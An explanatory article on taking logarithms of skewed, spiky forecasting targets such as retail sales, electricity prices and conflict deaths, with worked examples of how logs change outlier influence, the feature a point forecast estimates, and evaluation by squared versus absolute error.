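# Taking logarithms of skewed, spiky targets before point forecasting: effects on outliers, accuracy and evaluation

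## Skewed and spiky targets, and what a point forecast is

Forecasters in retail, energy and conflict research often deal with quantities that are usually small but occasionally very large. They commonly fit a model to the logarithm of the quantity, then exponentiate the output to return to the original units. On a log scale, the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000, so the largest observations are less extreme relative to the rest. Taking logarithms also changes which feature of the distribution of possible outcomes the forecast estimates, and whether it helps depends partly on how error is measured.

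The target, written y, is the quantity being forecast, such as a single device's daily sales. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) describes daily forecasts for each item among Amazon's own devices. Sales jump on Black Friday, on Prime Day and around Christmas, and popular items outsell the others. The paper's histogram of the raw figures leaves out everything above the 95th percentile to keep the plot readable.

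In Europe's day-ahead electricity market, an auction sets a price for each delivery period of the following day. Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri (2026), in *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting*, studied hourly prices from January 2020 to January 2026 in six areas, from Spain to Finland. All six series contain large spikes, which are short-lived values far above the usual level of a series. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) attributes price spikes to unpredictable weather, power outages and transmission failures. Electricity prices also plunge suddenly.

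Deaths in armed conflict are the most skewed case. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2025) examines monthly deaths by country in conflicts involving at least one state. Between 2000 and 2022, about 86.7% of country-months had no deaths, while the top 1% of observations held nearly 75% of the deaths. Always forecasting zero would therefore be right most of the time but miss every death. For grid cells roughly 55 km wide, the share of zeros reaches 99%, according to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), which describes a forecasting competition run by the Violence Early Warning System.

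### What a forecaster knows, and what a point forecast is

The conditional distribution of y describes how likely different values of y are, given what is known when the forecast is made, such as the date, the selling price and last week's sales. It can look very different from a histogram of past values. For example, device sales over a whole year are skewed partly because the year includes Black Friday. Once the forecaster knows that tomorrow is Black Friday, the plausible values are centered on a high level and may be roughly symmetric around it.

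A point forecast is a single number issued for a future value. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Forecasting*, use the term for the expected value, or mean, which is the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes. In practice, a forecaster might equally report the median, the value that the outcome has an even chance of exceeding. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking people for "some" point forecast and then judging them by "some" score is not meaningful, since different forecasters may be reporting different features of their distributions.

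The ambiguity would not matter if the mean and the median were equal, as they are in a symmetric distribution. In a right-skewed distribution, with many small values and a long tail of large ones, the mean is usually higher than the median. In the conflict data as a whole, the median is zero and the mean is positive.

### Skew, heavy tails and spikes

Skew often comes with a heavy tail or spikes, and writers tend to treat the three as the same thing, but a target can have one without the others.

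A target with an exponential distribution and a mean of 100 is a simple example of skew. The probability that it exceeds a value t is exp(−t/100), so its median is 100 × log 2, or 69.3, and it is below its mean 63% of the time. Its tail is not heavy, though, because the probability of exceeding t falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 100-unit increase in t, which makes very large values practically impossible.

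A heavy tail falls off more slowly than an exponential one, which is the dividing line used in *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020). Under the test in *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013), a distribution has a heavy right tail if the expected value of exp(ty) is infinite for every positive t. The exponential target fails this test because that expectation is finite whenever t is below 1/100. The lognormal, the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is normally distributed, passes, as does the Pareto, whose tail shrinks like a power of y.

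The difference hardly shows in the middle of the distribution. One can choose a lognormal and a Pareto with exactly the same mean and median as the exponential target:

| Distribution (mean 100, median 69.3) | Chance of exceeding 300 | Chance of exceeding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.0% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Lognormal | 4.4% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Pareto | 2.9% | 1 in 360 |

Of the three distributions, the exponential is the most likely to produce a value above 300. For values above 1,000 the order is reversed, and the Pareto is about sixty times as likely as the exponential to produce one.

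Some power-law tails are so heavy that the mean is infinite. If the probability of exceeding y shrinks like y to the power −α, the mean is finite only when α is above 1, and the variance only when α is above 2. The Pareto in the table has α of about 1.94, so its variance is infinite. Petropoulos and colleagues explain that when α is between 1 and 2, the average of past observations can settle so slowly that no realistic amount of data gives a reliable estimate of the mean. They name pandemics and wars as phenomena whose mean appears to be infinite. The true mean for wars must be finite, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive and a distribution with an upper limit always has a finite mean. It is still hard to estimate, because the data stop far short of the limit.

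Spikiness depends on the order of the observations in time. Shuffling the hours of a year of electricity prices would leave the histogram unchanged, including its skew and tail, but would break up any runs of expensive hours. Extreme values that cluster, as they did during the European energy crisis of 2022, give a forecaster some warning of the next one, unlike isolated extremes.

Spikes can also occur with little skew. If a price series jumps up and down about equally often and equally far, its distribution may be close to symmetric. Skew can also occur in data with no time dimension, such as the sales of many products on a single day. *Sales Distribution of Consumer Electronics* (2010) examined digital cameras sold by 23 Japanese retail chains on 1 April 2005. A lognormal curve fitted the sales volumes of all but the three best-selling models.

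### Why one number cannot sum up a skewed target

The exponential target has a mean of 100 and a median of 69.3, but its most likely values are close to zero. Neither number indicates that one outcome in ten exceeds 230, or that one in a hundred exceeds 460. A shop that ordered 100 units would have enough stock on 63% of days, and one that ordered 69 would have enough on half of them. A shop that wanted to run out only one day in ten would need to order 230.

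Hegre and colleagues point out that a 1% chance of 120 conflict deaths, with no deaths otherwise, has a mean of 1.2, the same as a 60% chance of two deaths and a 40% chance of none. Only the first situation carries the risk of a massacre, yet its median is zero while the second's is two, so an early-warning system based on medians would rank the more dangerous country lower. For this reason the organisers asked for whole distributions in their 2023/24 competition. Many users still need a single figure to place an order or submit a bid, and the choice of figure depends on the cost of being wrong.

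### Squared error gives the mean, absolute error the median

Most evaluations of point forecasts use the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, or the squared error, the square of that distance.

Suppose a target has five equally likely outcomes: 20, 40, 60, 80 and 300. The median is 60 and the mean is 100. A forecast of 60 has an average absolute error of 64 and an average squared error of 12,000. A forecast of 100 has a higher average absolute error, 80, but a lower average squared error, 10,400. Of all possible forecasts, 60 has the lowest average absolute error and 100 has the lowest average squared error.

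The general result takes one line for each measure. For a forecast x, the expected squared error is

E[(y − x)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − x)².

The choice of x doesn't affect the variance, so the best forecast is the mean, which makes the second term zero. For absolute error, raising x slightly brings the forecast closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome below. The expected error therefore changes at the rate P(y < x) − P(y > x), which is zero at the median, where the two probabilities are equal. Only the number of outcomes on each side matters, so if the 300 in the example became 800, the median would still be 60, while the mean would double to 200. Like the mean, a model fitted by squared error is sensitive to extreme values, so a few spikes can shift its forecasts for ordinary days.

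Statisticians call a score consistent for a feature of the distribution, such as the mean, if reporting that feature gives the lowest expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

How much error a forecaster adds by reporting the mean when the median is optimal, or the reverse, depends on the skew. In *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) give the example of a skewed normal distribution with a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120. Reporting the mean instead of the median raises the expected absolute error only from 0.192 to 0.195, and reporting the median instead of the mean raises the expected squared error from 0.060 to 0.062. They concede that the differences may not look impressive. The increases are larger for the exponential target, where the same substitutions raise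 the absolute error from 69.3 to 73.6 and the squared error from 10,000 to about 10,940.

Penalties of this size can reverse a ranking. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and compared several forecasters. One knew the process that generated the data and reported the true conditional mean each day; another reported 0.05 every day regardless of the data. The constant forecast had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, although its mean squared error was far worse, 7.61 against 5.07. The informed forecaster had the higher absolute error because it reported the mean. Reporting the conditional median, which in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean, would have cut its absolute error to 0.86.

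Means are also convenient because, unlike medians, they add up. The exponential target's total over two independent days has mean 200, the sum of the daily means. The median of that total is 167.8, well above the 138.6 obtained by adding the daily medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses the same gamma distribution for the total, scaled to a daily mean of 1 instead of 100, to argue that forecasters who need daily or store-level forecasts to sum to a correct total should evaluate them by squared error. A retailer who adds up median forecasts for a warehouse order will tend to order too little.

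### The log procedure and its two decisions

With these pieces in place, the usual way of forecasting through logarithms has five steps:

1. Replace each past value y by z = log y.
2. Fit a model to the z values, usually by minimising squared error.
3. Use the model to forecast a future z.
4. Exponentiate that forecast to obtain a forecast of y in the original units.
5. Score the forecast against the outcome.

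More follows this routine to forecast device sales and reports the errors in sales units. Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative values, so forecasters use a similar function when a target can take them. Randahl and colleagues fit their model to log(y + 1), and Grivas and colleagues use a function that behaves like a logarithm for large positive or negative prices. Both groups reverse the transformation before evaluating their forecasts.

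In step 1 of the procedure, the forecaster chooses the scale for fitting, which determines how strongly extreme values influence the model and which feature of the distribution it estimates. Minimizing squared error in logs estimates the mean of log y, and exponentiating that mean gives a number below the mean of y. In step 5 someone, often a different person, chooses the scale for scoring, which determines the number a forecaster should report. Scoring in logs usually means using the squared log error, which is the squared difference between the log of the forecast and the log of the outcome. If fitting and scoring both use logs, exponentiating the forecast doesn't affect the score, because the scorer takes its log again.

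The conflict forecasting competitions kept the same subject but changed the scale used for scoring. In the first one, as Bracher and colleagues describe it, teams forecast the change in log(deaths + 1), and the organisers calculated errors on that log scale. For the 2023/24 round, Hegre and colleagues made the number of deaths the target and chose to evaluate the forecasts in those units. In both rounds, teams could fit their models to either logs or counts.

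## How a few spikes pull a forecasting model

Forecasters usually carry out step 2 of the log procedure by least squares, the method that minimises the sum of squared errors. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, derives the condition under which this is the best choice. Suppose each observation y equals the model's prediction f plus an independent error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The density of the observation is then proportional to exp(−(y − f)²/2σ²). Multiplying the densities of n observations and taking the logarithm gives

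log L = −n log σ − (n/2) log 2π − (1/2σ²) Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)².

Only the last term depends on the predictions, so the coefficients that make the data most probable are the ones that minimize the sum of squares.

Least squares gives the most probable model when errors are normal, and normal errors almost never include a spike. An error of ten standard deviations has a density exp(−50) times that of a zero error, or about 2 in 10²². When such an error does occur, least squares moves the prediction toward that observation, even if that causes large errors elsewhere. Under a Laplace distribution, an error of ten scale units has a density exp(−10) times that of a zero error, or about 1 in 22,000, and the most probable model is the one with the smallest total absolute error. Hodson recounts that when Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error is optimal for normal errors, he let Arthur Eddington add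 a footnote saying that absolute error often did better in practice, because observations usually include some outliers.

### The pull of a single spike

Suppose we fit a constant c by least squares to ten days of sales, nine at 10 and one at 1,000. The derivative of the sum of squared errors is −2Σ(yᵢ − c), so each day pulls c towards its own value in proportion to its residual, yᵢ − c. At c = 10, the ordinary days have residuals of zero and the spike has a residual of 990, so c rises. The residuals balance at c = 109, where the nine ordinary days are each 99 below the fit and the spike is 891 above it. The fit is then too high by 99 on every ordinary day, about ten times the actual sales.

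In a regression with several features, the derivative for each coefficient multiplies every residual by that feature's value on the day. A spike therefore moves the coefficients of whichever features were large at the time, even if they had nothing to do with it. Suppose a model of electricity prices has a separate level for each day of the week, and one Tuesday has a price of 1,000 while all other days have a price of 10. If the model is fitted to the last 56 days, it forecasts 134 for every Tuesday until the spike leaves the window eight weeks later. With a window of 1,456 days, it forecasts only 14.8, but the effect lasts four years. These are the shortest and longest of the five windows that *Variance Stabilizing Transformations for Electricity Price Forecasting in Periods of Increased Volatility* (Uniejewski, 2025) compares.

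Forecasters of electricity prices describe the same effect. According to *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, outliers pull the coefficients towards values that fit the spikes better, which increases the errors in periods without spikes. Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) make the same point in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, before training small neural networks on German prices. Both papers give this as the reason for applying a variance-stabilising transformation, which makes the spread of the series depend less on its level. *Variance stabilizing transformations for electricity spot price forecasting* (Uniejewski, Weron and Ziel, 2017) notes that the logarithm is the most common choice for markets with only positive prices.

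Fitting a constant to the logs of the ten sales figures and exponentiating the result gives 15.8 instead of 109. The table shows how the fit changes when the tenth day takes other values. It includes the square root, a milder transformation close to the one Lipiecki and Uniejewski use.

| Sales on the tenth day | Fit on the original scale | Fit on the square-root scale | Fit on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
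| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 109 | 36.1 | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,009 | 165 | 20.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 5.0 |

When the spike grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the original-scale fit rises by 900 and the log-scale fit by about 4. Multiplying one of the ten values by 10 always multiplies the log-scale fit by the tenth root of 10, or 1.26. The log-scale fit would reach 109 only if sales on the tenth day were about 237 billion.

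The spike's share of the squared error, however, is the same on both scales. Its residual is nine times that of each ordinary day, both on the original scale (891 against 99) and in base-10 logs (1.8 against 0.2), so it accounts for 90% of the total in both cases. With one odd value among n days that are otherwise identical, the share is always (n − 1)/n. In real sales data, ordinary days also vary, and taking logs usually enlarges that variation relative to the spike, so the spike's share tends to fall. Even if one day still dominates the squared error in logs, the transformation hasn't necessarily failed, because that day's residual now moves the forecast much less.

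Taking logs slows the growth of a spike's influence but doesn't cap it. Grivas and colleagues use a log-like function, the inverse hyperbolic sine, and found that the spikes in their six price areas almost disappeared from the plots. *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018) reports that the same function makes spikes less severe but does not remove them completely. These findings are compatible, because the function turns a price 100 scale units above the median into 5.3 and one 1,000 units above it into 7.6, so the larger price still counts for more, though not by much. Capping the influence requires a different loss function, such as the Huber loss that Taggart (2022) studies in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*.

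### Small values gain influence

The last row of the table shows the drawback of this damping. Replacing the spike with a day of 0.01 lowers the mean only from 10 to 9.0 but halves the log-scale fit. If the tenth value were 0.0001, the mean would still be 9.0 and the log-scale fit would be 3.2.

The derivative of the log-scale fit c with respect to the tenth value y is c/(10y), which measures how strongly that day affects the fit. On the original scale the derivative is always 0.1. The two are equal when all ten days are at 10. At y = 1,000 the log-scale derivative is 0.0016, so one extra unit of sales hardly matters. At y = 0.01 it is about 50, and adding 0.01 to that day's sales raises the fitted constant by roughly 0.36. Hodson notes that 0.001 is as far from 1 in logs as 1,000 is.

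Taking logarithms gives small values more influence on the fit, which is a drawback when those values are unreliable. A shop that runs out of stock early in the day records very low sales however strong demand was, and after a log transformation that day can distort the fit more than a day of record sales.

When hydrologists fit, or "calibrate", models that turn rainfall into river flow, floods dominate the squared errors, so they use logs to reduce that influence. *Which range of streamflow data is most informative in the calibration* reports on an hourly model fitted to 658 catchments in the United States and France. Fitting it to the highest half of the flows gave parameters similar to those from the full record, and the top 10% of flows had the most influence. Taking logs balanced the contributions of high and low flows.

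Thirel, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *On the use of streamflow transformations for hydrological model calibration*, tested how far this shift carries over to the simulated flows. They fitted a four-parameter daily model to each of 325 French catchments, on data from 1985 to 1995, using a measure equivalent to squared error. They repeated the fit with each of 11 transformations of the flow, ranging from the square, which favours floods, to the inverse square, which favours droughts. For every day they ranked the 11 simulations by absolute error in the original units, then sorted the days from lowest to highest flow.

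On the Fecht, a river in eastern France, the fits to squared and untransformed flows often ranked first at high flows, and the fits to inverse flows often ranked first at low ones. Across the catchments, the most extreme transformations did badly outside the range of flows they emphasised. Thirel and colleagues class the logarithm as a generalist, good for medium flows and acceptable at both extremes. They used ranks so that they could compare droughts with floods, accepting that ranks ignore how much better one fit is than another. The results therefore show where each fit is closest to the observed flow, but give little indication of how much water a forecaster would misjudge by choosing the wrong one.

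### Errors, costly spikes and predictable spikes

The online textbook chapter *Regression Metrics* describes how fitting by squared error gives up accuracy on many easy points to reduce one large residual. This pull toward spikes is useful if large errors do disproportionate damage, and harmful if the spikes are corrupt measurements.

If the 1,000 in the ten-day example is a typing error for 10.00, the right fit is 10. Taking logs brings the fit down to 15.8, which is still 58% too high, while correcting the record would remove the error completely. Logs also damp a real spike just as much as a mistyped one.

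Suppose instead that the spike is real and that such days arrive at random, one in ten on average. The mean is then 109 units a day, so a shop that needs the total for the next ten days should plan for 1,090 units. Ten times the log-scale fit is only 158. The spike's pull on the forecast is correct here, because each day's mean should include the chance of a spike.

Ten days are too few to estimate that mean reliably. A ten-day window contains no spike 35% of the time, one spike 39% of the time and two spikes 19% of the time, giving averages of 10, 109 and 208. The corresponding log-scale fits are 10, 15.8 and 25.1, which vary much less but, apart from the first, are much lower. Least squares estimates the mean whether or not the errors are normal, but spikes make the estimate less precise. Taking logs restores some of that precision by estimating a number lower than the mean.

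Petropoulos and colleagues write that predicting spikes in electricity prices is particularly important in practice because the decisions with the greatest impact are usually made in extreme situations. They describe some research that tries to forecast the spikes themselves, for example with models in which the market switches between a normal and a spiking state, and other research that uses outlier detection and robust estimators to forecast ordinary prices better. A log transformation mainly helps with forecasting ordinary prices, so a trader whose profits depend on a few extreme hours may get little from it.

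A feature can account for a spike with a known cause, such as a holiday, but no such feature is available for a power station that fails without warning. If the sales of 1,000 fell on a holiday, a regression with a holiday indicator fits 10 for ordinary days and adds 990 for the holiday. The spike then has no effect on the estimate for ordinary days, so the forecaster doesn't need logs to protect that estimate. The holiday effect still rests on one observation, and taking logs changes it from adding 990 to multiplying by 100. If ordinary sales later double to 20, the original-scale model forecasts 1,010 for the next holiday and the log-scale model forecasts 2,000.

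Even a spike with a known cause can make later forecasts worse. Wolff, Olivares and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition*, studied this at Amazon, where forecasts matter most during and after promotions because stock is more likely to run short. Two of the company's neural networks forecast too much demand after a peak because they take recent demand as an input, and the high values carried over into later forecasts. The researchers trained the networks on quantile loss, a relative of absolute error, so squared error wasn't the cause.

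The researchers' new model, SPADE, uses advance information about promotions and holidays to mark the peaks. It replaces each peak in the input history with the last ordinary value before it, and a separate component forecasts the peaks from earlier peaks and the calendar of coming events. In a test on a year of sales, its median forecasts for the products most affected after holidays and promotions had 30% lower error than those of whichever of the two older networks was more accurate overall. Transforming only the target would not have solved this problem. Electricity forecasters usually transform past prices along with the target, which damps spikes in both.

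### Why tree ensembles respond differently

A regression tree splits the data with yes-or-no questions about the features and forecasts the average target in each final group, or leaf. Random forests average many such trees, and boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A linear model applies the same coefficients to every day, so a spike that changes one of them can alter forecasts throughout the year. In a tree, a spike changes the average only in its own leaf. *Median of Forests for Robust Density Estimation* (2025) uses this locality to explain why forests that estimate probability densities withstand distant outliers, and the same holds for regression once the splits are fixed.

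Suppose a leaf of a regression tree contains 19 days at 10 and one at 1,000. It forecasts 59.5 for any day that falls into it, but the spike doesn't affect the other leaves. If the leaf averages logarithms instead, it forecasts 12.6 after conversion back to the original scale.

The spike can also affect where a tree splits the data. A standard tree chooses the split that reduces the squared error most. With 50 busy days at 12, 49 quiet days at 8 and one spike of 1,000, separating the spike reduces the squared error by about 970,000. Separating the busy days from the quiet ones, with the spike left out of the calculation, reduces it by about 400. In logs the two reductions are about 21 and 4, so separating the spike still reduces the error more, but by a factor of about 5 instead of about 2,400.

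The 2021 paper *Generalised Boosted Forests* found this behaviour in simulations of count data. It explains that the splits isolating an outlier reduce squared error the most, so outliers strongly influence the structure of the trees. Training points that often shared a leaf with an outlier got forecasts that were too high, and a second forest partly corrected them. Using a split to isolate a spike does more harm in a shallow tree than in a deep one, where later splits can still find the ordinary pattern.

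Outliers in the target can affect a tree's forecasts, and so can transforming the target, because each forecast is an average of target values. By contrast, *Random boosting and random^2 forests* (2020) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of a feature leaves a tree unchanged, and that outliers among the features hardly matter. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) attributes the slower improvement of trees under heavy-tailed noise to the averaging, not to the tree structure. It suggests clipping extreme target values, or dividing the observations in each leaf into groups and taking the median of the group averages.

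Shi, Shepherd and Li (2026), in *Wilcoxon Random Forests for Robust Distributional Prediction*, instead use the ranks of the outcomes to choose splits. Raising the largest value from 1,000 to 10,000 doesn't change its rank, so the splits stay the same. In their simulations the method estimated quantiles better than a standard forest when outcomes were skewed or their spread varied, and about equally well when errors were symmetric with constant spread.

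Experiments with transformed targets fit this account. *The When and How of Target Variable Transformations* (Nuyts and Davis, 2025) compares four kinds of model on ten public datasets with uneven target distributions. Taking logs typically improved two linear regressions and a support vector model but made little difference to boosted trees. Nuyts and Davis suggest that the models' linearity plays a role. Uniejewski likewise found larger gains for a linear model with over 150 inputs than for a neural network with five hidden neurons, and expects the benefit to shrink further in more flexible models.

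The pull of spikes can't fully explain the gains from logs. The support vector model in Nuyts and Davis's comparison penalises large errors in proportion to their size, not their square, and it still improved with logs. Logs can also straighten a curved relationship between the features and the target, which helps a linear model much more than a tree.

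## What the logarithm does to shape and spread, and to zeros

Forecasters often take logs for a reason other than the pull of spikes. They expect the logarithm to make a skewed target normal, and least squares works best with normal errors. The log of a lognormal target is normal by definition, but the log of another skewed target may be only roughly normal or far from it.

### Three skewed targets in logs

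Skewness can be measured as the average cubed deviation from the mean, in units of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, positive when the right tail is longer and negative when the left tail is longer. The table gives the skewness of the three targets from the first section before and after two transformations. Before transformation, all three have a mean of 100 and a median of 69.3.

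| Distribution | Skewness of y | Skewness of the cube root of y | Skewness of log y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 0.17 | −1.14 |
| Lognormal | 4.2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pareto | undefined (infinite variance) | 3.9 | 2 |

The exponential target comes out of the logarithm skewed the other way. Any exponential target can be written as y = μE, where μ is its mean and E is an exponential variable with mean 1. Then log y = log μ + log E, and

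P(log E ≤ z) = P(E ≤ e^z) = 1 − exp(−e^z).

This distribution has its long tail on the left and is the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as each year's highest flood. On the original scale, the 1st percentile is 68 below the median and the 99th is 391 above it. In logs, the 1st percentile is 4.2 below the median and the 99th is only 1.9 above it. The logarithm pulls in the large values but stretches the small ones even more. The cube root is gentler and puts the two percentiles 3.1 below and 3.6 above the median, which is close to symmetric.

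The Pareto target has the opposite problem. If it never falls below a minimum y₀, the probability that it exceeds t is (y₀/t)^α, and so

P(log(y/y₀) > z) = e^(−αz).

The logarithm of a Pareto target has an exponential distribution, with a skewness of 2 whatever the Pareto tail index α. The logged target's one-in-a-thousand value is 5.9 standard deviations above its mean, compared with 3.1 for a normal variable, so a forecaster still has to deal with spikes after taking logs.

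A long left tail in the logs suggests that the logarithm was too strong and that a square or cube root might suit the target better, while a long right tail suggests that the target has a heavier tail than a lognormal.

### Normal residuals and normal histograms

Hodson's derivation of least squares assumes that the errors around the model's predictions are normal. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the target, although people usually inspect the target's histogram before and after taking logs.

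The target's histogram can make a model's residuals seem more or less skewed than they are. A year of device sales looks skewed partly because it includes Black Friday, but a model that uses the date as an input may already have normal residuals, and taking logs could only make them less normal.

Suppose instead that a retailer pools thousands of products, and that each product's sales are exponential around an average μ that the model is given. If log μ is normal across products with a standard deviation of 2, the pooled logs have a skewness of only −0.18 and look close to normal. But the model already accounts for μ, and the log residuals that remain still have a skewness of −1.14. The lognormal curve that fitted sales of most Japanese digital cameras describes this kind of pooled data, because it compares different cameras on one day. It does not show how a single camera's sales would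 scatter around a forecast.

Non-normal residuals make the fit less precise. They also make two things less reliable: prediction intervals that assume normality, and the simplest formula for recovering the mean of y from a forecast of log y. Moderate non-normality usually harms the fit less than residuals whose spread changes from day to day.

### Making the spread independent of the level

Least squares gives every observation the same weight. If one product sells about 10 units a day and another about 1,000, and forecasts for both are typically off by 30%, the errors are about 3 and 300 units. The higher-selling product then contributes 10,000 times as much to the sum of squares. In logs, both errors are about 0.3.

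The general recipe for choosing a variance-stabilising transformation is called the delta method. Let the target have mean μ and a standard deviation σ(μ) that depends on the mean, and replace the transformation g by a straight line near the mean:

g(y) ≈ g(μ) + g′(μ)(y − μ), so Var(g(y)) ≈ g′(μ)² σ(μ)².

The right-hand side is constant if g′(μ) is proportional to 1/σ(μ). When the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, g′(μ) is proportional to 1/μ and g is the logarithm. When the variance is proportional to the mean, as it is for a Poisson variable (the standard model for counts of independent events), g′(μ) is proportional to 1/√μ and g is the square root. When the standard deviation doesn't depend on the mean, g is linear and the target needs no transformation. Taking logs would then make the spread depend on the mean. A standard deviation of 10 becomes about 0.2 in logs at a mean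 of 50 and about 0.02 at a mean of 500.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, use this argument for epidemic counts and note that the straight-line approximation works only when outcomes are close to their mean. They simulated counts with mean μ and variance μ + μ²/10, a common model for counts more variable than a Poisson variable. The standard deviation is 105% of the mean when the mean is 1, 45% when it is 10, 33% when it is 100 and 32% when it is 1,000. The logarithm therefore equalises the spread when the mean is high but not when it is low, because the randomness of small counts then dominates.

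A forecaster can estimate which case applies by plotting the size of errors against the level of the forecast on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 suggests using the logarithm, and a slope of one half suggests the square root. Bosse and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Europe, one to four weeks ahead, using an error measure that grows with the spread of the outcome. The slope was always somewhat below 1. The log transformation therefore overcorrected a little, leaving slightly larger errors for small targets, while the square root undercorrected, leaving larger errors for big ones.

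### Equal spread without normality

The exponential target shows that equal spread and normality are separate goals. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so the delta method leads to the logarithm and gives a log-variance of about 1. The exact log-variance is π²/6, or 1.64, at every level, because log y = log μ + log E and log μ is constant for a given day.

The delta method gives too small a log-variance for an exponential target because the target often lies far from its mean. For a lognormal target whose standard deviation equals its mean, the exact log-variance is log 2, or 0.69, and the approximation is too large. When the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, the exact log-variance of a lognormal is within 1% of the approximate value of 0.01.

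Logs therefore fully equalise the spread of the exponential target but leave it clearly skewed. The cube root makes it nearly symmetric, but the standard deviation of the cube root still doubles whenever the mean rises eightfold. No power of y both equalises the spread and makes the target symmetric. For a model fitted by least squares across products or seasons of very different sizes, the logarithm is usually the better choice, because unequal spread lets the largest products dominate the fit. For a single product with a stable level, the cube root may be better.

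A log transformation can remove only the variation in spread that depends on the level. If Monday sales are less predictable than Tuesday sales at the same average, they remain less predictable after taking logs.

### Adjustable and log-like transformations

The Box–Cox family includes the powers and the logarithm in one formula:

(y^λ − 1)/λ for λ ≠ 0, and log y for λ = 0.

With λ = 1, the Box-Cox transformation only shifts the target, and with λ = 1/2 or 1/3 it is a rescaled square or cube root. As λ approaches zero, it approaches log y, so a forecaster can tune the strength of the transformation by adjusting λ. It doesn't work for negative values, and when λ is zero or negative it doesn't work for zeros either.

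Zeros and negative values have become common in European electricity prices since the mid-2010s, as Uniejewski notes. Forecasters there usually standardise each price first, writing x = (y − m)/s, where m is the median of the training window. The scale s is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the prices from m. Some multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when prices are normal. They then apply a function that is defined for every x:

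- **The signed Box–Cox transformation** applies ((|x| + 1)^λ − 1)/λ to the size of x and restores the sign. It is log(|x| + 1) with the sign restored when λ = 0. Lipiecki and Uniejewski use it with λ = 0.5.
- **The inverse hyperbolic sine**, asinh(x) = log(x + √(x² + 1)), is nearly a straight line around zero and approaches log(2x) for large positive x. For large negative x it approaches the same curve with the sign reversed.
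- **The mirror-log**, which Uniejewski and colleagues introduced, is log(1 + c|x|) with the sign restored, where c is the slope at zero. They set c to 1/3 after a limited search.

The Yeo–Johnson transformation also accepts any value, but it works differently on each side of zero. For x ≥ 0 it is the same as the signed Box–Cox transformation. For x < 0 it is −((1 − x)^(2−λ) − 1)/(2 − λ), so a value of λ that compresses the right tail stretches the left one.

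| Transformation | x = −100 | x = 1 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Box–Cox, λ = 0.5 | −18.1 | 0.83 | 18.1 | 61.3 |
| Yeo–Johnson, λ = 0.5 | −676 | 0.83 | 18.1 | 61.3 |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | −5.3 | 0.88 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Mirror-log, c = 1/3 | −3.5 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

Yeo–Johnson suits a right-skewed target that only occasionally falls below zero. It is a poor choice for a price series with spikes in both directions, because it makes a plunge of 100 scale units nearly seven times as large.

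The choice among the other functions affects the middle of the distribution as well as the tails. *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* prefers the inverse hyperbolic sine because Box–Cox gave the transformed prices a distribution with two peaks. A transformation g turns a density f(x) into f(x)/g′(x), so the signed Box–Cox transformation with λ = 0 multiplies the density by 1 + |x|, which has a sharp minimum at the centre. If x is standard normal, the result has peaks at x = ±0.62 that are about a third higher than the centre. With λ = 0.5, the peaks are only about 9% higher. The inverse hyperbolic sine multiplies the density by √(1 + x²), which is smooth at zero, so a normal target keeps a single, flattened peak.

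Uniejewski added a slope parameter c to the inverse hyperbolic sine as well, by starting from a point further along the curve:

asinh(|x| + √(1/c² − 1)) − asinh(√(1/c² − 1)), with the sign of x restored.

Setting c = 1 gives the standard function, and a smaller c gives a milder one. After the transformation, a price 100 scale units above the median is 6 times as far from it as a price one unit above when c = 1, and 25 times as far when c = 0.1. The best settings varied considerably between markets and lengths of training window, so a value copied from another study may not suit a new series.

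### Why the scale must resist spikes

All of these functions are nearly straight around zero and bend further out, so the scale s determines which values they compress. If eight prices are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 and a ninth is a spike of 1,000, the spike is 950 above the median, about 27 times the range of the other eight.

The spike inflates the standard deviation to 318, so dividing by it puts the spike only 2.7 units above the mean, where the inverse hyperbolic sine has hardly begun to flatten. After the transformation, the spike's distance from the median is still 19 times the range of the other prices. Standardizing with the median and the adjusted MAD of 14.8 instead puts the spike 64 units above the median, and the ratio falls to 2.4.

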